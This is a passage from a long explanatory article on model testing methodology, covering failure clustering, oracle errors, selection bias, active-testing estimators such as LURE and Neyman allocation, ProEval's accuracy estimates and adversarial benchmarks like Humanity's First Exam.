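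This is good evidence that errors in the same cluster respond to the same repair. The improvement on other clusters is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that repairing one fault may partly repair related ones. But the figure stayed between 27% and 31% whichever cluster they used, so much of it may come from retraining itself, which can change the results of borderline cases at random. The experiment had no control retrained on the original data alone, which would have shown how much. An average over all the other clusters could also hide two clusters that share a cause and should count as one defect.

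Later work, including *DeepGD* (2023) and *CAFD* (2026), also uses clusters to compare ways of selecting tests, so its defect counts depend on the same assumption that similar failures have the same cause. *HiBug2* (2025) questions whether such groups are separate bugs, because fixing one can improve the model on related groups. For example, if a model fails on white objects and on sitting objects, an image of a white, sitting object belongs to both groups.

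A more direct check is to create failures with known causes and see whether the clusters recover them. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes sets built this way, including one that mixes 64, 40, 48, 72 and 56 failures from five injected causes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives a formula for scoring the match, which is the share of the ten inputs most clearly belonging to a discovered group that come from a given true group. If eight of the ten are negated praise, the score for that defect is 0.8. Because the formula compares each true group only with its best match, a method that split one defect into three clean groups would get a perfect score even though it counted the defect three times.

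### What people conclude from a group of failures

A group of failures becomes useful when someone can say what is wrong, but that description may be mistaken. To test how often this happens, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object detector did badly. Two algorithms had formed some of the groups, and others were random samples of errors. For each group, the students described a kind of image they thought the detector handled badly.

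The researchers then looked for up to 40 new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The rate was 73% for groups from one algorithm, 49% for groups from the other and 35% for the random errors. Only the first algorithm's rate differed significantly from the rate for the random errors.

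Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in an algorithm's group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues explain that the algorithms look for errors, so they can collect the few failures from a category that the model mostly handles well. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, including one that showed broccoli on pizza.

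A testing loop can lead to the same mistake, because it also searches for errors. Ten failures on negated praise don't prove that the parcel classifier misreads negated praise in general. To check, the company would need to take a fresh sample of such messages, chosen without regard to whether the classifier gets them right, and compare its failure rate on them with its rate on other messages. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for this step that tries to find every example fitting a description, not only the ones that fail.

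### When the oracle is wrong

All of this assumes that the reported failures are real. Suppose the oracle catches 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes. The table shows the results for 1,000 tests at a true failure rate of 2%, which random sampling might give, and at 40%, which a good loop might achieve.

| | 2% true failures | 40% true failures |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 20 | 400 |
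| True failures the oracle catches | 18 | 360 |
| Passes it wrongly flags | 49 | 30 |
| Reported failures | 67 | 390 |
| Share of reports that are false | 73% | 8% |

In general, if the true failure rate is π, the oracle catches a share s of failures and it wrongly flags a share f of passes, the share of reports that are real is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

An oracle that seems accurate can therefore be nearly useless when failures are rare. As models improve, random testing moves towards the first column, and a larger share of the failures it reports are false.

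In this example, the errors make the loop look worse than it is. It finds 20 times as many true failures as random sampling but reports only 5.8 times as many. The comparison assumes that the oracle is equally accurate on both sets of tests, and a loop that counts every report as a success tends to violate that assumption.

Suppose the classifier fails on 10% of tests with negated praise, and the oracle judges those tests with the accuracy given above. The oracle will report failures on 13.5% of them. Suppose also that the classifier fails on only 2% of sarcastic messages, but the oracle wrongly flags 30% of the passes. The oracle will then report failures on 31.2% of the sarcastic messages. Because that rate is higher, the loop will move to sarcasm, where 94% of the reported failures are false.

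An active learning loop tends to select ambiguous inputs because the oracle and the target model can interpret them in different but reasonable ways, and the loop counts the disagreement as a failure. It also records a failure when the target model is right but the stored label is wrong, then searches for similar inputs, which annotators may also have mislabeled. Clustering won't remove these false reports. For example, an oracle that consistently misclassifies sarcasm produces a cluster that looks like a defect in the target model.

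People can correct for this by checking a random sample of the reports from each method. If 46 of 50 reports from the loop are real but only 13 of 50 from random sampling are, the tester can multiply the loop's total by 0.92 and random sampling's total by 0.26. This corrects the comparison for false reports, but to find failures that the oracle missed, people also need to check some of the tests it passed.

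### SEA's audit

In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, five college students checked 1,000 random questions from SEA's search. They compared each answer with the Wikipedia paragraph GPT-4o had used to write the question, and all 1,000 passed.

With no errors in a sample of that size, the true rate of such errors is probably below 0.3%, or 60 in a run of 20,000 questions. That is far too few to explain the thousands of failures SEA found. But the students checked the questions against the source paragraph, which the target models did not see. This kind of check can't reveal a mistake in Wikipedia, and it can easily miss a question that is ambiguous to someone who hasn't read the paragraph.

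The perfect result is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's low score when it retried missed questions with the source text in the prompt. GPT-4o had written those questions from that same text. Scoring errors may partly explain the low score. The usual prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, but the prompt for this check did not. If the scoring program looked for a box, it would have marked correct answers without one as wrong.

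### ProEval's audit and the lower-bound argument

ProEval's oracle is an answer key written by the generator, Gemini 3 Pro. Four of the authors independently solved 80 random questions from the guided and unguided methods and found that the key was right on 72. They then looked at what the target model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had answered on the other eight:

| Target model's answer | Questions | Automatic verdict | Correct verdict |
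|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the key | 5 | pass | failure |
| A different wrong answer | 2 | failure | failure |
| The right answer, with flawed reasoning | 1 | failure | pass, if only the answer counts |

An answer key that was wrong 10% of the time led to the wrong verdict on six questions (7.5%). Five were missed failures and one was a false alarm. Huang and colleagues conclude that their reported failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate. They reason that a weaker model will very likely fail wherever a stronger one does, so an error in the key usually causes a missed failure rather than a false alarm.

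The sample is too small to establish that missed failures are more common than false alarms. If the two were equally common, at least five of six errors would be missed failures about 11% of the time. The reasoning also requires the generator to be stronger than the target model. That is plausible when Gemini 3 Pro writes questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not when Gemma 3 27B writes them, as in one comparison, or when the target is the strongest model available.

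Some questions also have no right answer. The prompts told the generator to solve each problem before giving the answer, but all five mathematics failures that Huang and colleagues print as examples come from flawed questions. One is the contradictory age puzzle. In another, a quiz player must have answered 11.25 questions correctly, and a third leaves 42.5 jelly beans in each bowl. The fourth asks about a rug but never gives the size of its square panels, and the fifth, about a heated rod, has at least two reasonable readings. The target model can "fail" such questions just by making a different assumption from the generator's.

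Huang and colleagues argue that the comparison between methods is still fair because all the methods used the same generator. This assumes that guided questions are faulty no more often than unguided ones, but the audit doesn't report results for the two separately. Overall, the audit suggests that false alarms affect at most about 7% of questions, too few to explain the 20-percentage-point gap between guided and unguided generation on GSM8K. The printed examples are not a random sample, but they give some reason to think that false alarms are more common among guided questions.

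## What the tests found say about the model's overall error rate

The parcel company can't tell how often its classifier is wrong from a list of failures, even a carefully checked one, because the loop picked tests that looked likely to fail. In the 1,000-input pool from the theory section, the model fails on 5.8% of inputs. If the loop puts 80 of its 100 tests in the bad region, the model fails on 32.4% of the 100 tests.

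This distortion is called selection bias. Kossen and colleagues warn that choosing the inputs a model is least sure about tends to overstate its loss, and that the effect is stronger for overconfident models. Such tests can therefore make one model look worse than another when it isn't.

### Weighting the results

A tester who knows how large the two regions are can remove the bias by giving each region its proper weight:

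estimated error rate = 0.1 × (failure rate in the bad region) + 0.9 × (failure rate elsewhere).

On average this gives 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8%, the true rate. A single run's estimate can still be far from that, because only 20 tests represent the other 900 inputs. In about two out of three runs, none of those 20 fails and the estimate is about 4.0%. If one fails, the estimate is about 8.5%.

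The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of

Σ<sub>h</sub> W<sub>h</sub>² p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>) / n<sub>h</sub>,

where W<sub>h</sub> is region h's share of the pool, p<sub>h</sub> is its failure rate and n<sub>h</sub> is the number of tests in it. The table compares four ways to spend 100 tests, ignoring the small gain from never drawing the same input twice.

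| Tests in the bad region | Tests elsewhere | Expected failures | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| left to chance | left to chance | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 72 | 12.6 | 1.75 |
| 80 | 20 | 32.4 | 2.9 |

The third row shows the split that measures the error rate most precisely. It uses Neyman allocation, which gives each region tests in proportion to N<sub>h</sub>√(p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>)), its size times the spread of its results. This product is 49 for the bad region and 126 for the rest, so the bad region gets 28% of the tests. The split that finds the most failures measures the error rate less precisely than random sampling does, even after the correction.

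Weighting also requires every input to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A loop that always runs the highest-scoring candidate fails this requirement, and weighting cannot correct for the inputs it would never select. The simplest remedy is to choose the first tests at random and keep their results separate from the rest. Thirty random tests give an unbiased estimate by themselves, though with a standard error of 4.3 points.

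### Active testing and the LURE weights

Active testing doesn't need regions with known sizes. It gives each input its own chance of selection, based on a surrogate model π that predicts the right label. In the version that Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2021, the chance of drawing input i is

q(i) ∝ Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y | x<sub>i</sub>) L(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y),

where f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the target model's output and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong that output is if the true label is y. If the tester only counts errors, this becomes one minus the surrogate's probability for the target model's answer. An answer that the surrogate thinks is 70% likely to be right scores 0.3.

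The correction is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. It multiplies the loss on the m-th test by

v<sub>m</sub> = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q(i<sub>m</sub>)) − 1)

and averages the results, where N is the size of the pool and M is the number of tests. Suppose the first of 100 tests comes from a pool of 1,000. An input with the ordinary chance of 1/1,000 gets a weight of 1. If its chance was five times higher, the weight is 0.28, and if it was five times lower, the weight is 4.6. A failure that the surrogate didn't expect therefore counts about 16 times as much as one it did.

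With a perfect surrogate, a single test would give the exact error rate. If the surrogate gave each of the 58 failing inputs a 1/58 chance of being selected, the first test would find a failure with a weight of 0.058, which equals the error rate. The test would be unnecessary, though, because the surrogate would already identify every failure.

A more realistic surrogate might predict only that inputs in the bad region fail 40% of the time and the others 2%. The rule then puts 69% of the tests in the bad region, and the standard error is 2.3 points, the same as for random sampling. When the tester only counts errors, sampling in proportion to an accurate chance of failure is no more precise than random sampling, as long as every input has some chance of failing, because the heavy weights on the rare failures elsewhere cancel the benefit. Kossen and colleagues describe expected loss as the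 best possible target when the labels are unknown, but for error counts the square root of the chance of failure works better, lowering the standard error on this pool to 1.8 points.

The rule is more useful with a graded loss. Log loss, for example, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, so it varies from input to input in ways a surrogate can partly predict.

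### Letting the surrogate fill in the missing results

LURE has other weaknesses, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, set out to fix. The weights depend on what the surrogate believed at the time of each test, so poor early guesses stay in the estimate. Their alternative uses the surrogate to predict the loss on every input in the pool, tested or not:

R = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y | x<sub>i</sub>) L(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y).

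Suppose the surrogate estimates that the classifier's answers to four messages have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 of being right. The estimated error rate is the average probability of being wrong, which is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.70)/4 = 25%. New labels change the estimate only when the surrogate is retrained on them.

Because this method has no weights, the tester can pick inputs without randomness. The acquisition function selects inputs where more labels could reduce the surrogate's uncertainty and where doing so would affect the estimated loss. The method outperformed LURE on image classifiers. However, any error in the surrogate carries over into the estimate, whereas a poor surrogate makes LURE noisier but not biased.

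### Active testing on large language models

Berrada and colleagues tried both estimators on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They built each surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, and never updated it. With a fixed surrogate, new labels can't change the second estimator's result, so it is useless as a running measurement. The second estimator did well in only one of their comparisons, on a hate speech dataset, so they relied on LURE.

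Across four text classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median squared error of LURE's estimates was 32% lower than that of random sampling. Its estimates were therefore typically about 18% closer to the true value, roughly the improvement a tester would get from 47% more random labels. However, the tests estimated log loss rather than the error rate, and a median can hide occasional runs in which one large weight makes the estimate badly wrong.

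The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even when the target was ten times larger. It could also choose the tests without any output from the target, which then has to process only the selected inputs instead of the whole pool.

A tester with only one run can't compare repeated runs to see how reliable the estimate is, so Berrada and colleagues resample that run's weighted losses many times and measure how much their average varies. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the right value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs once there were at least 100 labels. These intervals are for the estimator's squared error, not the model's loss, so a tester can't report them as the margin of error around a score.

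Wrong labels caused the method to fail when the larger model served as its own surrogate on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The model's loss was above 5 on 45 sentences, meaning it gave the stored label a probability below 0.7%, and 75% of those sentences had the wrong label. The surrogate was probably sure of the right answer on the mislabeled sentences and gave them little chance of selection. When one was selected, its very large loss was multiplied by a large weight.

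Removing all 136 sentences with a loss above 3, only 1.4% of the pool, solved the problem. But about a third of them were labeled correctly, so the filter also removed some of the model's worst real errors. It also requires labels for the whole pool, which a tester who needs active testing doesn't have. A stronger surrogate isn't always safer, since the smaller one didn't have this problem on the same data.

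### Dividing the pool by difficulty

LURE does worse when models write out their answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that LURE failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks, whether the surrogate's uncertainty came from token probabilities or semantic entropy. The researchers attribute this to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target, the question gets a low chance of selection and a large weight, and such mismatches are common.

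Their method returns to regions:

1. A small surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. Questions on which all ten answers agree in meaning form one group. The rest form four groups of equal size, ordered by semantic entropy.
3. Each group gets labels in proportion to N<sub>h</sub>(√(p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>)) + 0.75), where p<sub>h</sub> is the average share of the surrogate's answers that match its most common one.
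4. The tester samples at random within each group and weights the groups by size.

The added 0.75 makes this a cautious version of Neyman allocation. Since the square root can't exceed 0.5, no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. In the 1,000-input pool, the ideal ratio is 3.5, and the failure-hunting split's ratio is 36.

At 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% below that of random sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 expert labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones. On one benchmark, grouping the questions and sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the error by 9%, and the adjusted allocation brought the total reduction to 16%. The method performed nearly as well as an ideal version that uses the target's true spread in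 each group. At 100 labels it appeared to do five points better than the ideal version, which suggests that gaps of this size can be simulation noise.

These steps bring a modest gain, but none of them uses the target model's results, so the tester can settle the whole plan before collecting any labels.

### ProEval's accuracy estimates

Huang and colleagues report much larger savings for the half of ProEval that measures accuracy. It uses a method called Bayesian quadrature. After t tests, the estimated error rate is the average of the Gaussian process's predictions over all M inputs, and the variance of that estimate is the average of their remaining covariances:

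S<sub>t</sub> = (1/M) Σ<sub>j</sub> μ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>)

V<sub>t</sub> = (1/M²) Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>j′</sub> k<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>j′</sub>).

ProEval picks the test that lowers V<sub>t</sub> most, so it tends to pick inputs that resemble many others, whether or not the model is likely to fail on them.

The tests compared the method with random sampling and four versions of active testing. The target model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the labeling budget was 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 labels. Each active testing version used a standard surrogate, either logistic regression or a random forest, and corrected the results with LURE or simpler importance weights. The table averages the published errors over nine datasets.

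| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Datasets on which it beat random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.7 | |
| Active testing, random forest, simple weights | 7.1 | 3 of 9 |
| Active testing, logistic regression, simple weights | 7.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Active testing, random forest, LURE | 8.0 | 3 of 9 |
| Active testing, logistic regression, LURE | 8.1 | 3 of 9 |
| ProEval with other models' results, random inputs | 2.7 | 9 of 9 |
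| ProEval with other models' results, chosen inputs | 1.5 | 9 of 9 |
| ProEval with trained embeddings, random inputs | 5.6 | 6 of 9 |
| ProEval with trained embeddings, chosen inputs | 7.3 | 4 of 9 |
| ProEval with standard embeddings, random inputs | 9.2 | 1 of 9 |
| ProEval with standard embeddings, chosen inputs | 10.6 | 2 of 9 |

Only the ProEval variant that uses other models' results on the same questions consistently outperforms all the baselines, although Huang and colleagues state that their variants do so in general. This variant keeps most of its advantage even when it picks inputs at random. Selecting inputs instead of sampling at random improves it further, but made the average error worse in both variants with embeddings. As in the search for failures, ProEval seems to benefit mainly from the information about other models that it has before the run.

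Huang and colleagues point to the high variance of importance sampling as a difficulty for the active testing versions. With so few labels, one heavily weighted failure can dominate the estimate. Among 13 tests, a failure with a weight of 4.6 raises the estimated error rate by 35 percentage points. Every score was also either pass or fail, and for such scores sampling by expected loss has no advantage over random sampling, even with an accurate surrogate. These surrogates had learned from other models, so they were probably not fully accurate. The figures are averages of only five runs, so most of the small differences between active testing and random sampling could be chance.

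Random sampling is also a weak baseline at this budget. On GSM8K, several versions of ProEval that round each prediction to pass or fail all missed the true error rate by 4.2 percentage points, as they would if they predicted no failures and the true rate was 4.2%. Random sampling with 13 labels missed by 4.0 points, so it was hardly better than assuming that the model never makes a mistake.

### Benchmarks made of failures

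After a search, a team may want to keep the failures as a benchmark for other models. The original model's score on this benchmark is meaningless, because the benchmark contains only questions it failed. Comparisons with other models can also be misleading. Suppose two models each fail on 58 of the 1,000 inputs, and 10 of those failures are shared. On a benchmark of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second 83%, although they are equally accurate on the whole pool.

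Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to such benchmarks for this reason. They argued that developers could top the ranking with models that are "different without being better". They also warned that selecting examples the first model fails leaves out skills it has already mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills without its score changing.

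Adversarial benchmarks consist of questions chosen or written to defeat a model. Their supporters were responding to models that had reached or passed human scores on the standard benchmarks while still failing simple tests. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote questions to fool a model about whether one sentence follows from another, and other people checked the answers. There were three rounds, and the model in each later round was trained on questions from the earlier ones. The paper presents the resulting benchmark as a measure of progress even for future models.

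Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the results depend on the adversary, the model that the questions are chosen to defeat. They took four existing datasets and 18 models, and used each model in turn as the adversary to filter out easy questions. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations, removes the questions that most of them get right, and repeats. The researchers then ran all 18 models on the remaining questions.

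Filtering with stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. Almost every model dropped several places when it was its own adversary, and none rose. The remaining questions were also those on which human annotators had agreed least.

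Phang and colleagues drew a milder conclusion than Bowman and Dahl. When every model scores close to chance, a few answers can change their ranking, so some instability is likely on any very hard test. Stronger models still tended to do better on the benchmarks written by people. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the adversary scored clearly below chance while most other models scored near it, but the researchers had only two adversaries to examine and couldn't say how general this is. They consider adversarial benchmarks viable if testers compare many models and don't judge difficulty by the adversary's own score. They suggest that filtering with several adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it wouldn't fix the shortage of clear labels.

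Keeping only the questions a model fails raises the share with wrong labels, as in a testing loop. If 2% of the questions in a collection have wrong labels, and a good model fails all of those and 10% of the rest, then 17% of the questions it fails have wrong labels.

Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of 2,500 specialist questions, may have suffered from this. Its makers removed any question that an AI model answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The filter may not be the only cause, because questions at the edge of human knowledge are also hard for their authors.

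### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google released a benchmark that selects for failure much less strongly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected tasks that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They kept a question only if at least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be simple and relatable, and a failure on it had to look absurd. They then left out or merged most of the questions that passed, and the final exam has 136 families of four related prompts, or 544 prompts in total.

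If all five models answered a question correctly 98% of the time, independently on each attempt, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing the filter over the twenty attempts. The exam therefore includes questions that models usually answer correctly, and the five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

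Repeating the questions also helps with a problem in any suite of saved failures. If a model gets a question wrong half the time, the loop may save that question after a wrong answer. When the tester runs it again, the unchanged model will pass half the time, and without repeated runs a pass will look like an improvement.

These scores don't measure a model's error rate in everyday use, because the questions were selected rather than randomly sampled from what people ask. The five models used in the filter may also be at a slight disadvantage against the others. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model came first, so there is no obvious sign that the exam favours its maker.

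Google launched the exam with a three-week public competition. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the competition offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Bowman and Dahl had proposed something similar, with frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark and occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Such a contest involves a separate search for each model, so no model has to answer questions chosen because another model failed them.

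### Comparing versions over time

If the parcel company runs a new search on each version of its classifier, the failure counts won't show whether the classifier is improving. If it finds 32 failures in the old version and 20 in the new one, the new version may be better, or the second search may have started with inputs that led to fewer failures. The count could also rise when the classifier has improved, if the company used a better search tool the second time.

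A fixed suite avoids this because both versions are tested on the same messages. Suppose the company has 1,000 randomly chosen, labelled messages. The old version fails on 58 of them and the new one on 48, having fixed 15 failures and introduced 5. The error rate has fallen by one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.45 points, since only the 20 messages whose results changed add uncertainty. If the company had drawn a separate random sample of 1,000 for each version, the standard error would be 1.0 points, and each sample would have to be about five times as large to match the fixed suite's precision.

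Detecting a small improvement in a good model still requires a very large test suite. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples.

The company can keep the failures from its searches in a second suite and run that suite on every new version to check whether old defects have come back. The suite can't track the overall error rate, and it is unlikely to reveal new defects. SEA's questions and AdaTest's saved tests both missed weaknesses when researchers reused them on other models, and a repair can create defects that didn't exist when the company saved its tests.
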